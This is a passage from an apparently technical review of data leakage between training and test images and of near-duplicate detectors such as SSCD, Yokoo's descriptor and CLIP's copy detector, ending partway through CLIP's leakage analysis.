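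Truong and colleagues tested the method on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of scans for ten tasks on different organs. They searched the database for 443 scans it contained, for lightly altered versions of those scans, and for 444 scans that were supposed to have no copy there. The method flagged 96% of the copies on average, and its lowest rate was 88%, for scans rotated by five degrees. It also flagged 64 of the 444 scans.

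That rate of false alarms would be a burden. If 10 of 1,000 new scans had a copy in the database, the program would flag nearly all 10, along with about 143 that had no copy. However, some of the apparent false alarms in the test were real duplicates. Truong and colleagues found 28 pairs of possible duplicates in the original collection, mostly brain scans, including one pair that differs only in brightness. They did not measure whether these pairs affect any model's score.

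### Grape leaves under several names

Researchers often test on a second dataset to guard against leakage, but this works only if the two datasets don't share pictures. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease* (Canoski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) compares nine public image collections for identifying leaf diseases. Some are augmented or repackaged versions of earlier collections. The best-known collection is the grape portion of PlantVillage, which has 4,062 photographs taken under controlled conditions.

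Suppose a larger collection contains every PlantVillage grape photograph, and 80% of the collection is used for training. The training set will then include about 80% of PlantVillage's grape test images. High accuracy on those test images would look like success on a new dataset, even though the model was trained on most of them.

Canoski and colleagues therefore looked for identical pictures across the collections before interpreting such tests. They hashed the decoded pixels instead of the files. This method still misses resized or rotated copies, and several of the collections consist largely of augmented images. The search can therefore prove that two collections overlap, but not that they are independent.

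All ten networks in Canoski and colleagues' benchmark scored 100% on New Plant Diseases, an augmented collection, and at least 99.6% on PlantVillage. They scored between 86.6% and 89.7% on GVLiD, which has photographs from real vineyards. Leakage may have contributed to the perfect scores. If the makers of New Plant Diseases augmented the photographs before splitting them, versions of one photograph could be on both sides of the split. Canoski and colleagues kept the official split and checked only that no file was in two parts of it, which would not reveal different versions of the same photograph.

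Plain backgrounds are another likely cause of the high scores. Canoski and colleagues cite an experiment on PlantVillage in which a model given only a few background pixels did far better than chance. Augmentation alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since the networks reached only 80 to 85% on GLHCD, another augmented collection.

### Neighbouring frames in driving videos

Successive video frames may differ only by a small movement of the car. If a random split puts 70% of a video's frames in the training set, a test frame has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in that set.

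In *D-LeDe* (2025), Babu, Pandey and colleagues examined two driving datasets in which a model has to find cars, people and other objects. For KITTI, they used the first 5,231 labelled images for training and the other 2,250 for testing. This split acts like a random one because KITTI's file numbers evidently do not follow the order of filming. Images 1453 and 5442, for example, are almost identical. The same perceptual hash appeared in 851 pairs of a training and a test image, and more than 27,000 pairs had hashes that differed in at most ten bits. They split the other dataset, Cirrus, by driving sequence, using five for training and two for testing. Only 47 pairs in Cirrus had hashes that differed in at most ten bits, and none had the same hash.

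They then deliberately copied a random 10% of the 1,790 test images into the Cirrus training set, removed the same number of other images to keep its size constant, and retrained the model. They repeated this ten times with different random choices. Mean average precision, the detection score averaged over object types, rose from 48.6 to 59.5.

The leaked images alone can hardly account for those 11 points. If the model had become perfect on the leaked tenth and stayed the same on the rest, the score would have risen by only about five points. Most of the gain must come from other test frames, which show the same roads, and often the same vehicles, as the leaked ones, so training on a few frames of a video can help the model on many of the others.

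Babu and colleagues propose using such deliberate leaks to test for existing leakage. If adding 10% and then 20% of the test images to the training set raises the score by no more than 5% at each step, they conclude that the original split already leaked. KITTI met this condition, but its score started at 85.2, which left little room for improvement. An easy test set without leakage could give the same result. The matching hashes are better evidence of leakage. Nobody retrained the model on a KITTI split by drive, so how much leakage inflated its score is unknown.

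### Splitting by group

The remedy for repeated subjects is to assign each group of related pictures entirely to the training set or the test set. A group might be all the photographs of a lesion or patient, all the pictures of a plant, or all the frames of a video. Suppose a clinic has ten photographs of five lesions: four of lesion A, two each of B and C, and one each of D and E. The clinic wants seven photographs for training and three for testing.

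| Split | Training set | Test set | Test photographs with their lesion in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A1, A2, A4, B1, C1, C2, E1 | A3, B2, D1 | 2 of 3 |
| Grouped by lesion | A1, A2, A3, A4, C1, C2, E1 | B1, B2, D1 | 0 of 3 |

Both splits have the same sizes, and the grouped one discards nothing. With real data, unequal group sizes make it harder to reach exact proportions or keep the same mix of diagnoses in each set.

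Images must be split into training and test sets before any step that makes several pictures out of one. Canoski and colleagues divided the 490 vineyard photographs in HERMOS, another collection in the grape-leaf benchmark, before cutting them into 13,852 patches, so all patches from one photograph stayed in the same set. Babu and colleagues cite a study of brain MRI in which splitting the data slice by slice inflated accuracy by 40 to 55% on small datasets and by 20 to 45% on larger ones.

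The groups of images kept together in a split also have to be large enough. ISIC (2020) supplies lesion and patient IDs for the 33,126 training images of its 2020 competition. Cassidy and colleagues counted 32,701 lesions and 2,056 patients, or about 16 images per patient. Almost every lesion has a single photograph, so splitting by lesion would differ little from splitting by image. If 80% of the lesions were randomly assigned to the training set, a patient with 16 lesions would have a 97% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. A network could then score higher on the test set by recognising a patient's skin, or the camera and lighting of one visit.

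Grouping images by lesion requires complete and correct lesion IDs. In the 2019 competition's training set, 2,084 images have no lesion ID, and the 18 mislabelled pairs in HAM10000 show that existing IDs can be wrong. Searching by embedding before the split can find some of the related images that the IDs fail to link.

### Whether a second photograph of a lesion is a copy

Gröger and colleagues count two photographs of one lesion as near-duplicates. Cassidy and colleagues don't, and they kept such photographs in their data because the images differ in magnification, angle and lighting and may each contain useful detail. For the balanced version of their cleaned set, ISIC lists 9,810 images and 6,558 identified lesions, though some images may lack a lesion ID.

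Much of this disagreement disappears once deletion and splitting are treated as separate decisions. A second photograph of a lesion can be worth keeping in the training set because it shows how the lesion varies from shot to shot. If that photograph is in the test set while the first is in the training set, it can make the score misleading. Cassidy and colleagues therefore have a good reason to keep repeats, but it doesn't justify splitting them at random.

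Whether the score is misleading depends on what it is meant to predict. Most skin benchmarks are meant to measure how well a model would diagnose people it has never seen, so no patient should appear in both the training and test sets. A clinic that monitors known patients will have earlier photographs of the same moles, so a fair test of its model could use those for training and photographs from later visits for testing. A random split would still be wrong, because it would let the model train on later photographs and be tested on earlier ones.

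The same reasoning applies to driving and plant images. A bus company with a fixed route may reasonably test on roads that are in the training data, if the test drives took place on later days. A carmaker whose customers drive anywhere needs to test on roads that are not in the training data. A grower using a disease detector in one vineyard can test it there the next season, but a company that sells the detector to other growers should hold out whole vineyards for testing.

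## The Image Similarity Challenge: detecting cropped, recoloured and watermarked copies

The Image Similarity Challenge was a 2021 competition in which more than 200 participants tried to match edited photographs to their originals among a million candidates. Facebook organised it to improve content moderation. Two detectors from this work, SSCD and a network by Shuhei Yokoo, are now commonly used to keep benchmark images out of training sets. Both can find many of the cropped, flipped and watermarked copies that a perceptual hash misses.

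*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) explains why a platform needs such a detector. Once a moderator has banned a picture, software can block later uploads of it. But users see at once whether the platform has blocked an upload, so they can alter the picture slightly and try again.

### A million originals and 40,000 distractors

The competition's dataset, DISC21, has 1 million reference images, another 1 million unlabelled images for training, and two sets of 50,000 queries, one for development and one for the final ranking. In each query set, 10,000 images are edited copies of reference images. The other 40,000 are distractors, which are edited images whose originals are not in the reference set. A detector should report no match for them, just as most uploads to a platform match nothing in its database.

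Software produced about 60% of the edited queries by applying random chains of edits. These included cropping, rotating, flipping, blurring and recolouring the picture, covering it with text or emoji, and pasting it onto another picture or into a screenshot of a social network. Eleven people made the rest with an image editor, spending about three minutes on each.

The organisers made the final queries harder. Editors displayed or printed some pictures and photographed them again. The organisers also slightly changed the pixels of some pictures so that a neural network would compute a different embedding.

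DISC21 counts two images as copies only if they come from the same flat source image, so it tests for near-duplicates and not for separate photographs of the same scene. The organisers removed the most obvious pairs of such photographs from the reference set, but *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that the remaining ones still caused errors. False matches often showed the same face or object from a slightly different angle.

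### One ranking for all queries

Each detector returned a list of query–reference pairs with a confidence score for each. The organisers merged the pairs from all queries into one list, sorted it by confidence and calculated the micro average precision:

µAP = Σᵢ p(i) · Δr(i)

Here p(i) is the precision among the top i pairs, and Δr(i) is the increase in recall from adding pair i. Suppose there are two copies to find, and the detector's top three pairs are correct, wrong and correct. Each correct pair adds 0.5 to recall, so the score is 1 × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.5, or 83%. If the wrong pair comes first, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.5, or 58%.

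A more common measure in image search ranks the results for each query separately and averages the scores, so it isn't affected when one query's false match has a confidence of 0.9 and another query's true match has only 0.5. Micro average precision is lower in that case, because the false match comes first in the merged list. It is therefore higher for detectors that work with one threshold for all images, which dataset cleaning also requires.

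### The winning entries

The challenge had two tracks. In the matching track, participants could compare images in any way they liked. In the descriptor track, they had to reduce each image to an embedding of at most 256 numbers, and the organisers compared these by distance.

The winner of the matching track combined 33 networks and compared parts of images separately. According to Papakipos and colleagues, it found the original about half the time even when only 6 to 12% of the picture remained after cropping. Severe crops and pictures pasted onto unrelated ones were the hardest edits overall. Each additional edit to an image also hurt matching more than the one before.

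The winning method stored about 900 gigabytes of data for the million reference images, while the embeddings in the descriptor track took up about 1 gigabyte. At 400 million images, these figures would grow to about 360 terabytes and 400 gigabytes, which helps explain why people who clean web-scale datasets use a single embedding per image.

In the descriptor track, a team called titanshield2 had the highest µAP, 74.2%, but did not share its full solution. Yokoo won first prize with 63.5%, and the next team scored 59.1%. At a threshold that gave 90% precision, Yokoo's detector found 55% of the copies.

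### SSCD: pulling copies together and spreading the rest apart

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which builds on SimCLR, a method for training networks without labels. Pizzi and co-author Douze also helped organise the challenge.

For each batch of 4,096 photographs, the training program makes two altered versions of every photograph. The network computes an embedding **z** for each of the 8,192 versions. For a version i and its partner j from the same photograph, the contrastive loss is

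loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(**z**ᵢ, **z**ₖ) / τ) ]

The sum runs over all versions in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. Training reduces the loss by moving partners closer together than unrelated versions. In a batch with only two unrelated versions, the loss is 0.02 if the partner has a cosine similarity to i of 0.8 and the unrelated versions have 0.6 and 0.2. If the partner has 0.6 and an unrelated version has 0.8, the loss is 4.02.

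This loss doesn't produce similarities that suit a single threshold. Suppose a beach photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to its copy and 0.6 to another beach, while a street photograph has 0.55 to its copy and 0.3 to another street. The loss is close to zero in both cases because each copy is clearly the nearest image. A threshold of 0.58 would accept the other beach as a copy and miss the real copy of the street photograph.

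Pizzi and colleagues therefore added a term that spreads the embeddings apart:

spreading loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(distance from **z**ᵢ to the nearest embedding of a different photograph)

N is the number of embeddings in the sum. Because of the logarithm, moving the nearest unrelated embedding from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the spreading loss as much as moving it from 0.5 to 1, so the loss acts mainly on embeddings that are very close together. Training minimises the contrastive loss plus λ times the spreading loss, with λ set to 30. When λ was above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the embeddings evenly but no longer kept copies close together.

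The spreading term makes the network worse at classification, because two different photographs of beaches should have similar embeddings for classification but distant ones for copy detection.

SSCD differs from SimCLR in several other ways:

- It pools each grid of pattern strengths with a generalised mean, which cubes the values, averages them and takes the cube root. For the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary mean is 1 and the generalised mean is about 2.5, so a pattern in one small area leaves a stronger trace.
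- The training edits include heavy blur, rotation, text, emoji and JPEG compression.
- Some training images are blends of two photographs, or contain a rectangle cut from another one. The network learns to match such an image to both sources.

### Score normalisation

Some pictures resemble almost everything. A photograph of an empty sky may be very similar to thousands of others, so a high similarity says little about whether one of them is a copy. Score normalisation corrects for this with a background collection that contains no copies of the query:

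normalised score(q, r) = cos(q, r) − β × (average similarity of q to its nearest background images)

Here q is the query, r is the reference image and β is a weight. With β = 1, a sky photograph with a similarity of 0.80 to a reference image and 0.75 to its background neighbours scores 0.05. A street photograph with similarities of 0.60 and 0.20 scores 0.40, so it ranks higher despite its lower original similarity.

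The table gives µAP on DISC21's development queries for successive versions of the network. All but the last version trained on ImageNet without its labels.

| Version | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 13.1% | 33.9% |
| Adapted SimCLR, no spreading term | 33.0% | 51.6% |
| Spreading term added | 50.4% | 64.5% |
| Text, emoji, rotation and JPEG edits added | 55.5% | 71.0% |
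| Blended images added | 56.8% | 72.2% |
| Trained on DISC21's training images | 61.5% | 72.5% |

Without normalisation, the spreading term added 17.4 points, more than any other single change. It also raised the share of copies whose original ranked first from 58.6% to 69.8%. Better-calibrated scores can't explain that increase, since the share depends only on the order of results within each query.

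The 48-point gain over SimCLR reported in the abstract comes from comparing networks trained on different images. When both are trained on ImageNet, the gain is 43.7 points. Some of that gain may come from training on edits like those in the test, a risk that Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge. But the version that scored 50.4% was trained without added text, emoji, rotation or JPEG compression, so most of the improvement does not depend on such close imitation of the test.

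Normalisation can cause dataset cleaning to miss real copies of common kinds of pictures, because it lowers the scores of pictures that resemble the background collection. Pizzi and colleagues also warn that SSCD may match different photographs of the same landmark, largely ignores text, and often misses a copy that fills only a small part of a collage. They recommend checking the matches further where high precision matters.

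### Yokoo's descriptor

In *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*, Yokoo (2021) also trained a network to give edited versions of the same photograph similar embeddings. During training, Yokoo compared each new image with 20,000 stored embeddings, many more than fit in one batch, which gave the network more unrelated images to learn from. One version in each matching pair had heavy edits like those in DISC21, and the other had only light ones.

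Yokoo trained in stages, with larger pictures and stronger edits each time. Later stages added DISC21's reference images as non-matches, then real pairs of queries and originals from the half of the development set with public answers. The table gives results on the other half:

| Stage | µAP | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel images, weak edits | 58.3% | 46.4% |
| 384-pixel images, stronger edits | 62.3% | 52.4% |
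| 512-pixel images, strongest edits, reference images as non-matches | 64.4% | 56.6% |
| Real query–original pairs added | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Negative embedding subtraction added | 77.4% | 68.9% |

The real pairs brought the largest gain, 11 points. Yokoo suggests that they helped because they include manual edits, which are hard to imitate with software. Without these pairs, the network scored only about three points more than SSCD did before normalisation, so much of its advantage seems to come from examples of the competition's edits.

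Negative embedding subtraction is a form of score normalisation that changes the embedding itself. DISC21's training set contains no originals of the queries, so any training image that resembles a query must be a false match. Yokoo finds the ten training images nearest to a query, subtracts 0.35 times their average embedding from the query's embedding, and rescales the result to length 1.

For example, if a query has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and all ten neighbours have (1, 0), the subtraction gives (0.45, 0.6), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). The query's similarity to those neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

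The complete method scored 63.5% on the final queries, about 14 points less than on the development queries. The new and harder edits probably account for most of the drop. The detector's recall on web images also depends on which edits people have made, but most web copies should be easier to detect because DISC21 deliberately overrepresents difficult edits.

### DataComp's removal of evaluation images

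*DataComp* (2023) is a benchmark for choosing training data. Participants select image–caption pairs from a fixed pool, train a standard model on them and test it on 38 tasks. A participant could raise the model's scores by selecting copies of the test images, so the organisers removed suspected copies from the pool beforehand.

They computed Yokoo's embedding for each downloaded image and discarded the image if its cosine similarity to any evaluation image exceeded 0.604169. On the challenge's data, this threshold gave a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%. CLIP reached the same precision only at a threshold of 0.96, where its recall was 2%.

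The 80% is higher than the 69% Yokoo reports at the same precision, possibly because the organisers' test included the development queries that Yokoo's network had trained on. That would itself be leakage. Even at 69%, the gap to CLIP would be very large.

They also tried milder edits that are common on the web: compression, flips, rotation, greyscale and changed proportions. Yokoo's network did better than a larger CLIP model on nearly all of them, except when pictures were severely stretched or squashed. Finding most of the copies using CLIP meant discarding more than twice as many images as using Yokoo's network.

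### ResNet, DINOv2 and CLIP on edited photographs

Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP for their leakage searches after comparing it with two other general-purpose networks: DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and a 152-layer ResNet trained to classify ImageNet pictures. For each of the 5,000 photographs from their threshold test, they searched Flickr30k, a collection of captioned pictures, and checked whether the original ranked first.

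All three networks found every unaltered photograph. On edited ones, their strengths differed:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Crops of 20, 50 or 100 pixels from each side | CLIP did well, DINOv2 poorly |
| Flips and diagonal rotations | CLIP did well on left–right flips; DINOv2 was weak on geometric edits overall |
| Shrinking to 128 or 256 pixels, and added noise | CLIP did well |
| Greyscale, inverted colours and red, green or blue tints | DINOv2 was the most robust; CLIP beat ResNet on tints |

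Ramos and colleagues preferred CLIP because crops and geometric edits were the most common changes they saw in copies across datasets. CLIP embeddings were also available for LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images. They did not test SSCD or Yokoo's network, so the comparison shows which general-purpose network is best but not whether any is good enough.

CLIP is probably not suited to detecting edited copies with a fixed similarity threshold. It often ranked the original first, but at a threshold of 0.95 it caught only 16% of the edited copies. For example, a cropped photograph might have a similarity of 0.90 to its original and 0.85 to the next image. That counts as a success in the ranking test, but a threshold of 0.95 rejects the match.

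The threshold has to be so high because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Two different photographs that both fit the caption "a dog on a beach" should have similar embeddings, so they can score nearly as high as an image and its edited copy. SSCD's spreading term counteracts this by pushing the embeddings of different images apart.

### Eighty false matches per test image

Web-scale collections also multiply the false matches. If CLIP's false-positive rate at the 0.95 threshold (at most about 2 in 10 million unrelated pairs) carried over to 400 million training images, the expected number of false matches for each test image would be

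400,000,000 × 0.0000002 = 80

For a benchmark of 50,000 test images, that makes 4 million false matches. If 2,500 of the test images each had one real copy in the training set and the detector found them all, fewer than one in a thousand flagged pairs would be real copies.

The same detector would have much higher precision on a small collection. Douze and colleagues give an example in which a detector searches 1 million reference images, finds 6,000 copies and makes 1,500 false matches, for a precision of 80%. With ten times as many reference images and no additional copies, it makes 15,000 false matches, and precision falls to 29%. By the same reasoning, at 400 million images it would make 600,000 false matches and precision would be 1%. Recall stays the same, because the detector still finds the same 6,000 copies.

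The figure of 80 shows the risk of false matches, but it is not a prediction of how many a real search would return. If every test image had about 80 false matches, a search of LAION-400M would flag nearly every test image, but Ramos and colleagues flagged at most 11% of any benchmark. So either the rate is lower for most images, or the false matches are concentrated on a few test images with many lookalikes.

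A small test also can't measure such low rates well. Comparing the 5,000 photographs with Flickr30k's 31,783 images makes about 159 million pairs, and a rate of 2.08 in 10 million corresponds to only 33 of them. Some of the 33 may be real duplicates within Flickr30k. Even if a test of that size found no false matches, the true rate could still be about 2 in 100 million, or eight false matches per test image among 400 million images.

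### Checking the threshold again

A collection's content, as well as its size, is a reason to check a threshold again, because the false-positive rate depends on how much unrelated images resemble one another. A web collection, for example, contains charts, logos and products on white backgrounds that a set of holiday photographs lacks.

With 90% precision and 80% recall on DISC21, Yokoo's detector would find 8,000 of the 10,000 copies and make about 890 false matches. The 50,000 queries and one million references form 50 billion pairs, so the false-positive rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million pairs.

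*DataComp* compared about 16.8 billion downloaded images with roughly 700,000 evaluation images and flagged 2.8% of the downloaded images, or about 470 million. At DISC21's rate, about 1.2% of the downloaded images would falsely match at least one evaluation image. The flagged images average about 670 per evaluation image, which seems far too many to be real copies, even though popular pictures recur often on the web. A large part of the 2.8% is probably false matches.

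This did little harm to *DataComp*. A false match removes one unneeded training picture out of billions, whereas a missed copy can distort a test score. The organisers had good reason to accept many false matches, but the 2.8% includes those matches, so it is not a leakage rate.

One audit shows the difference that manual inspection makes. For *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CAFT, a model that matches pictures with detailed descriptions, on about 27 million web images. They searched these for copies of their 25,417 test images, using Yokoo's network with *DataComp*'s threshold. The search returned 1,195 candidate pairs, but when they inspected the pairs, they confirmed copies of only 15 test images, or 0.06%.

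If each of the 15 had one match, about one candidate pair in 80 was real, compared with nine in ten on DISC21. Precision fell because there were hardly any copies to find, whereas a fifth of DISC21's queries have one, and not because the detector had become less accurate. At DISC21's false-positive rate, the search would have returned about 12,000 false matches, ten times as many as it did.

Without the inspection, Woo and colleagues might have reported a leakage rate of up to 4.7%. They removed the 15 confirmed images and rescored CAFT and two other models. Each model's average share of queries with a correct top result changed by at most 0.02 points. Removing so few images could hardly have changed it more. The search may have missed some heavily edited copies, but leakage would matter much only if it had missed hundreds.

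*MONET* describes a practical way to check a similarity threshold on a new collection. It uses SSCD with a threshold of 0.75, which gives 90% precision on DISC21. Random pairs from the new collection were sampled in similarity bands 0.05 wide, such as 0.70 to 0.75, and inspected by eye. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below it were related pictures, such as different shots from one series.

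That check still missed a systematic error. Two bar charts with the same template but different titles and data had a similarity of 0.92, and two different quotations printed beside the same portrait had a similarity of 0.91. Raising the threshold above 0.92 to separate them would miss many real copies. A perceptual hash easily told the charts apart, because their hashes differed in 20 of 64 bits, but not the quotations, whose hashes differed in only 4. *MONET* suggests also comparing the text in such images, which would also matter for benchmarks about charts and documents.

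Even when a large share of images is flagged, the matches can be real. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a Vietnamese model for matching images and text, used SSCD at a threshold of 0.8 and flagged 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC (71.9%) as near-duplicates of the model's training images. It flagged none in another test set, Crossmodal-3600, so the threshold was probably not too loose. Removing the flagged images left only 157 KTVIC test images, so the developers added the unflagged images from KTVIC's own training set to the test set.

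### Newer tests and detectors

DISC21 contains few deliberate lookalikes, so a high score on it doesn't show that a detector can tell a copy from a second photograph of the same thing. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) also uses the NDEC dataset, in which 24,252 of the 49,252 test queries are lookalikes chosen to be hard to distinguish from real copies. NDEC is closer to the task of cleaning a benchmark, where many of the top candidates are different pictures of similar things.

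Researchers still use DISC21 to develop detectors. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) notes that the competition allowed unlimited attempts on the development queries, so published papers report more results on them than on the final queries. Repeated attempts on the same queries can favour methods that happen to suit them, and Yokoo's 14-point drop shows how different the final queries are. A gain on the development queries alone is therefore weak evidence that a new detector would find more copies on the web.

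Dataset makers have mostly kept to the older detectors. In 2026, *MONET* and *ViCLIP-OT* still used SSCD, as *FineVision* had for its vision-language training set, and Woo and colleagues used Yokoo's network from 2021.

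## CLIP: measuring overlap after training

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned web images without first removing copies of test images, then measured how much the copies had affected its scores. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Removing test images before training guarantees that the model has not seen them, but developers must know in advance every benchmark on which anyone will test it. For each new benchmark, they would have to retrain the model or accept that copies might inflate its score by an unknown amount. OpenAI wanted to test CLIP on dozens of benchmarks and let others add more.

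CLIP has two networks that compute embeddings, one for images and one for text. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its caption and lowers it between the image and the other captions in the batch. For zero-shot classification, a researcher writes a short text for each class in a benchmark, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose text is most similar to the image.

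A test image that leaks into CLIP's training set comes with a caption instead of the benchmark's label. Memorising the caption may help CLIP name the breed if it reads "our golden retriever puppy", but probably won't if it reads "Rex on his third birthday".

### Earlier audits of JFT-300M and Instagram

Google researchers had already looked for test images in JFT-300M, the company's collection of 300 million web images with automatically assigned labels. They trained networks in two stages: pre-training on JFT-300M, then fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training set. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, compared embeddings to find near-duplicates, removed the affected images from four test sets and scored the networks again. The table gives accuracy for ImageNet, mean average precision for finding objects and average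 overlap for outlining them, each before and after the removal:

| Test set | Images with a copy in JFT-300M | Pre-trained on JFT-300M | Trained on ImageNet instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,536 of 50,000 (11.1%) | 79.2 → 79.3 | 77.5 → 77.5 |
| COCO, finding objects | 1,648 of about 8,000 (20.6%) | 57.1 → 56.8 | 54.0 → 54.0 |
| Pascal VOC 2007, finding objects | 201 of 4,952 (4.1%) | 81.4 → 81.5 | 76.3 → 76.5 |
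| Pascal VOC 2012, outlining objects | 84 of 1,449 (5.8%) | 75.3 → 75.1 | 73.6 → 73.3 |

The networks in the right-hand column serve as a control. They never trained on JFT-300M, so any change in their scores comes from the removed images being easier or harder than the rest. On Pascal VOC 2012, the JFT network lost 0.2 points and the control lost 0.3, so there is no sign that the copies inflated the JFT network's score. On COCO, only the JFT network's score fell, which suggests that the copies accounted for about 0.3 points of its 3.1-point lead.

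The Instagram collection contained far fewer test images. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, and inspected test images and their nearest neighbours by eye. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) puts the overlap they found at less than 0.5%, smaller than the overlap between the same benchmarks and ImageNet's training set. The Instagram collection was more than ten times the size of JFT-300M, so the source of the pictures evidently matters more than their number. JFT-300M derives from the data behind Google's image search, and ImageNet's makers also used search engines. The inspection by eye may explain part of the difference, because it removes false matches.

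### Both strategies on one collection

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, tried both strategies on JFT-300M. They trained one network on the whole collection and scored it on the full test sets and on the clean subsets. For the other, they first deleted every JFT image that matched a test image, fewer than 50,000 in all. The table gives the accuracies:

| Benchmark | Test images with a copy | Copies in training, full test set | Copies in training, clean subset | Copies deleted, full test set |
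|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6,470 (12.9%) | 87.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 435 (4.4%) | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 491 (4.9%) | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 600 (16.4%) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Oxford Flowers | 412 (6.7%) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Kolesnikov and colleagues saw no drastic difference between the two strategies. However, only comparing the two networks isolates inflation, because the gap between one network's full and clean scores also depends on how hard the leaked images are. For Pets, that gap is 0.4 points, but deleting the copies from training lowered the score by only 0.2, which suggests that the leaked images were slightly easier even without leakage. For ImageNet, the clean score is higher than the full score, which would suggest that leakage did harm, but deleting the copies lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Differences this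 small could also come from chance variation between two training runs. Still, they show that the comparison using only one network can miss an effect of a few tenths of a point or get its direction wrong.

Their conclusion that near-duplicates "barely affect" results has an exception. For a network trained only on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3% when they removed the 879 validation images that have a copy in the training set. This implies that the network got only about a quarter of those images right, as expected if most of the copies have a different label in the training set.

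The audits also differ on how many ImageNet validation images are in JFT-300M. Kolesnikov and colleagues found 6,470, about 17% more than the 5,536 that Sun and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that they used different detectors or thresholds.

### CLIP's duplicate detector

Radford and colleagues first searched for copies with CLIP's own image embeddings, which produced false matches and missed real copies. Pictures of different footballs, or of different flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity because the same words describe them. Real copies with fine textures, such as fur or stripes, sometimes had surprisingly low similarity if they had been resized with another algorithm. The algorithm used to shrink a striped picture determines whether the stripes blur together or turn into a new, coarser pattern.

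They therefore trained a separate network, a modified ResNet-50, to recognise edited copies:

1. A program takes a picture from CLIP's training data and makes an altered version. It crops, zooms, stretches, slightly rotates, recolours and compresses the picture, and changes its resolution with a randomly chosen resizing algorithm.
2. The network computes embeddings for a batch of 1,712 images.
3. Training pulls each picture and its altered version together with the contrastive loss that SSCD also uses, but without the term that spreads unrelated embeddings apart.

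They also replaced batch normalisation, which adjusts each image's values using averages over the batch. Those averages can reveal which images in a batch belong together, so the network could have found the pairs without learning to compare images.

After training on about 30 million images, the detector matched pictures to their altered versions with nearly 100% accuracy. This figure may overstate how well it finds duplicates in the full training set, because it only had to pick the right image from one batch. Among 400 million training images, far more unrelated ones could rank above the true copy. The listed edits also don't include watermarks, added text or mirroring, so the detector may miss copies altered in these ways.

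For each benchmark, Radford and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of the test images and manually set a threshold that kept precision high while finding as many copies as possible. Separate thresholds make sense for a detector without the spreading term, but they make the leakage rates depend partly on one team's judgement, which others cannot repeat without the training data.

### Separating leakage from luck

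Radford and colleagues put the test images above the threshold in the leaked subset and the others in the clean subset. They then computed the zero-shot accuracy of a large version of CLIP on each subset and on the full test set. Their main measure was the accuracy on the full test set minus the accuracy on the clean subset.

Leaked subsets are often small, so CLIP could do well on one by luck. The CLIP paper uses a binomial test to check this. The test gives the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if CLIP is exactly as accurate on leaked images as on clean ones. For example, if a benchmark has 110 leaked images and CLIP's clean accuracy is 80%, CLIP should get about 88 of them right. The probability of getting 97 or more right by luck is 1.7%.

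That is below the usual 5% limit for significance on a single benchmark. But with 35 benchmarks and no leakage effect, one or two would fall below 5% by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the limit by the number of tests. For 35 tests the limit is 0.14%, and to meet it CLIP would need at least 101 correct answers out of 110, or 92%.

A test this strict can easily miss real effects. If leakage had raised accuracy on the 110 images from 80% to 90%, CLIP would get about 99 right on average and would usually fall short of the 101 needed for significance. A nonsignificant result therefore does not show that leakage had no effect.

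### Small differences in 35 benchmarks

The detector found no copies in nine of the 35 benchmarks. Some of these contain synthetic or specialised pictures that people rarely post online, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. Others, such as ObjectNet, contain pictures newer than CLIP's training data. Across all 35 benchmarks, the median leakage rate was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%.

Leakage seldom changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The change was larger for seven benchmarks, and significant for two of these after Bonferroni correction. Radford and colleagues also calculated 99.5% confidence intervals for accuracy on the leaked images. By this measure, accuracy on leaked and clean images differed clearly in five benchmarks, and CLIP did worse on the leaked images in two of them.

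The largest gain was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a benchmark of 500 bird species with a leakage rate of 12.1%. Country211, in which a model has to tell in which of 211 countries a photograph was taken, had a higher leakage rate, 21.5%, but a gain of only 0.2 points. Since the gain equals the leakage rate times the gap between leaked and clean accuracy, dividing by the rate gives the gap:

Birdsnap: 0.6 / 0.121 ≈ 5 points

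Country211: 0.2 / 0.215 ≈ 1 point

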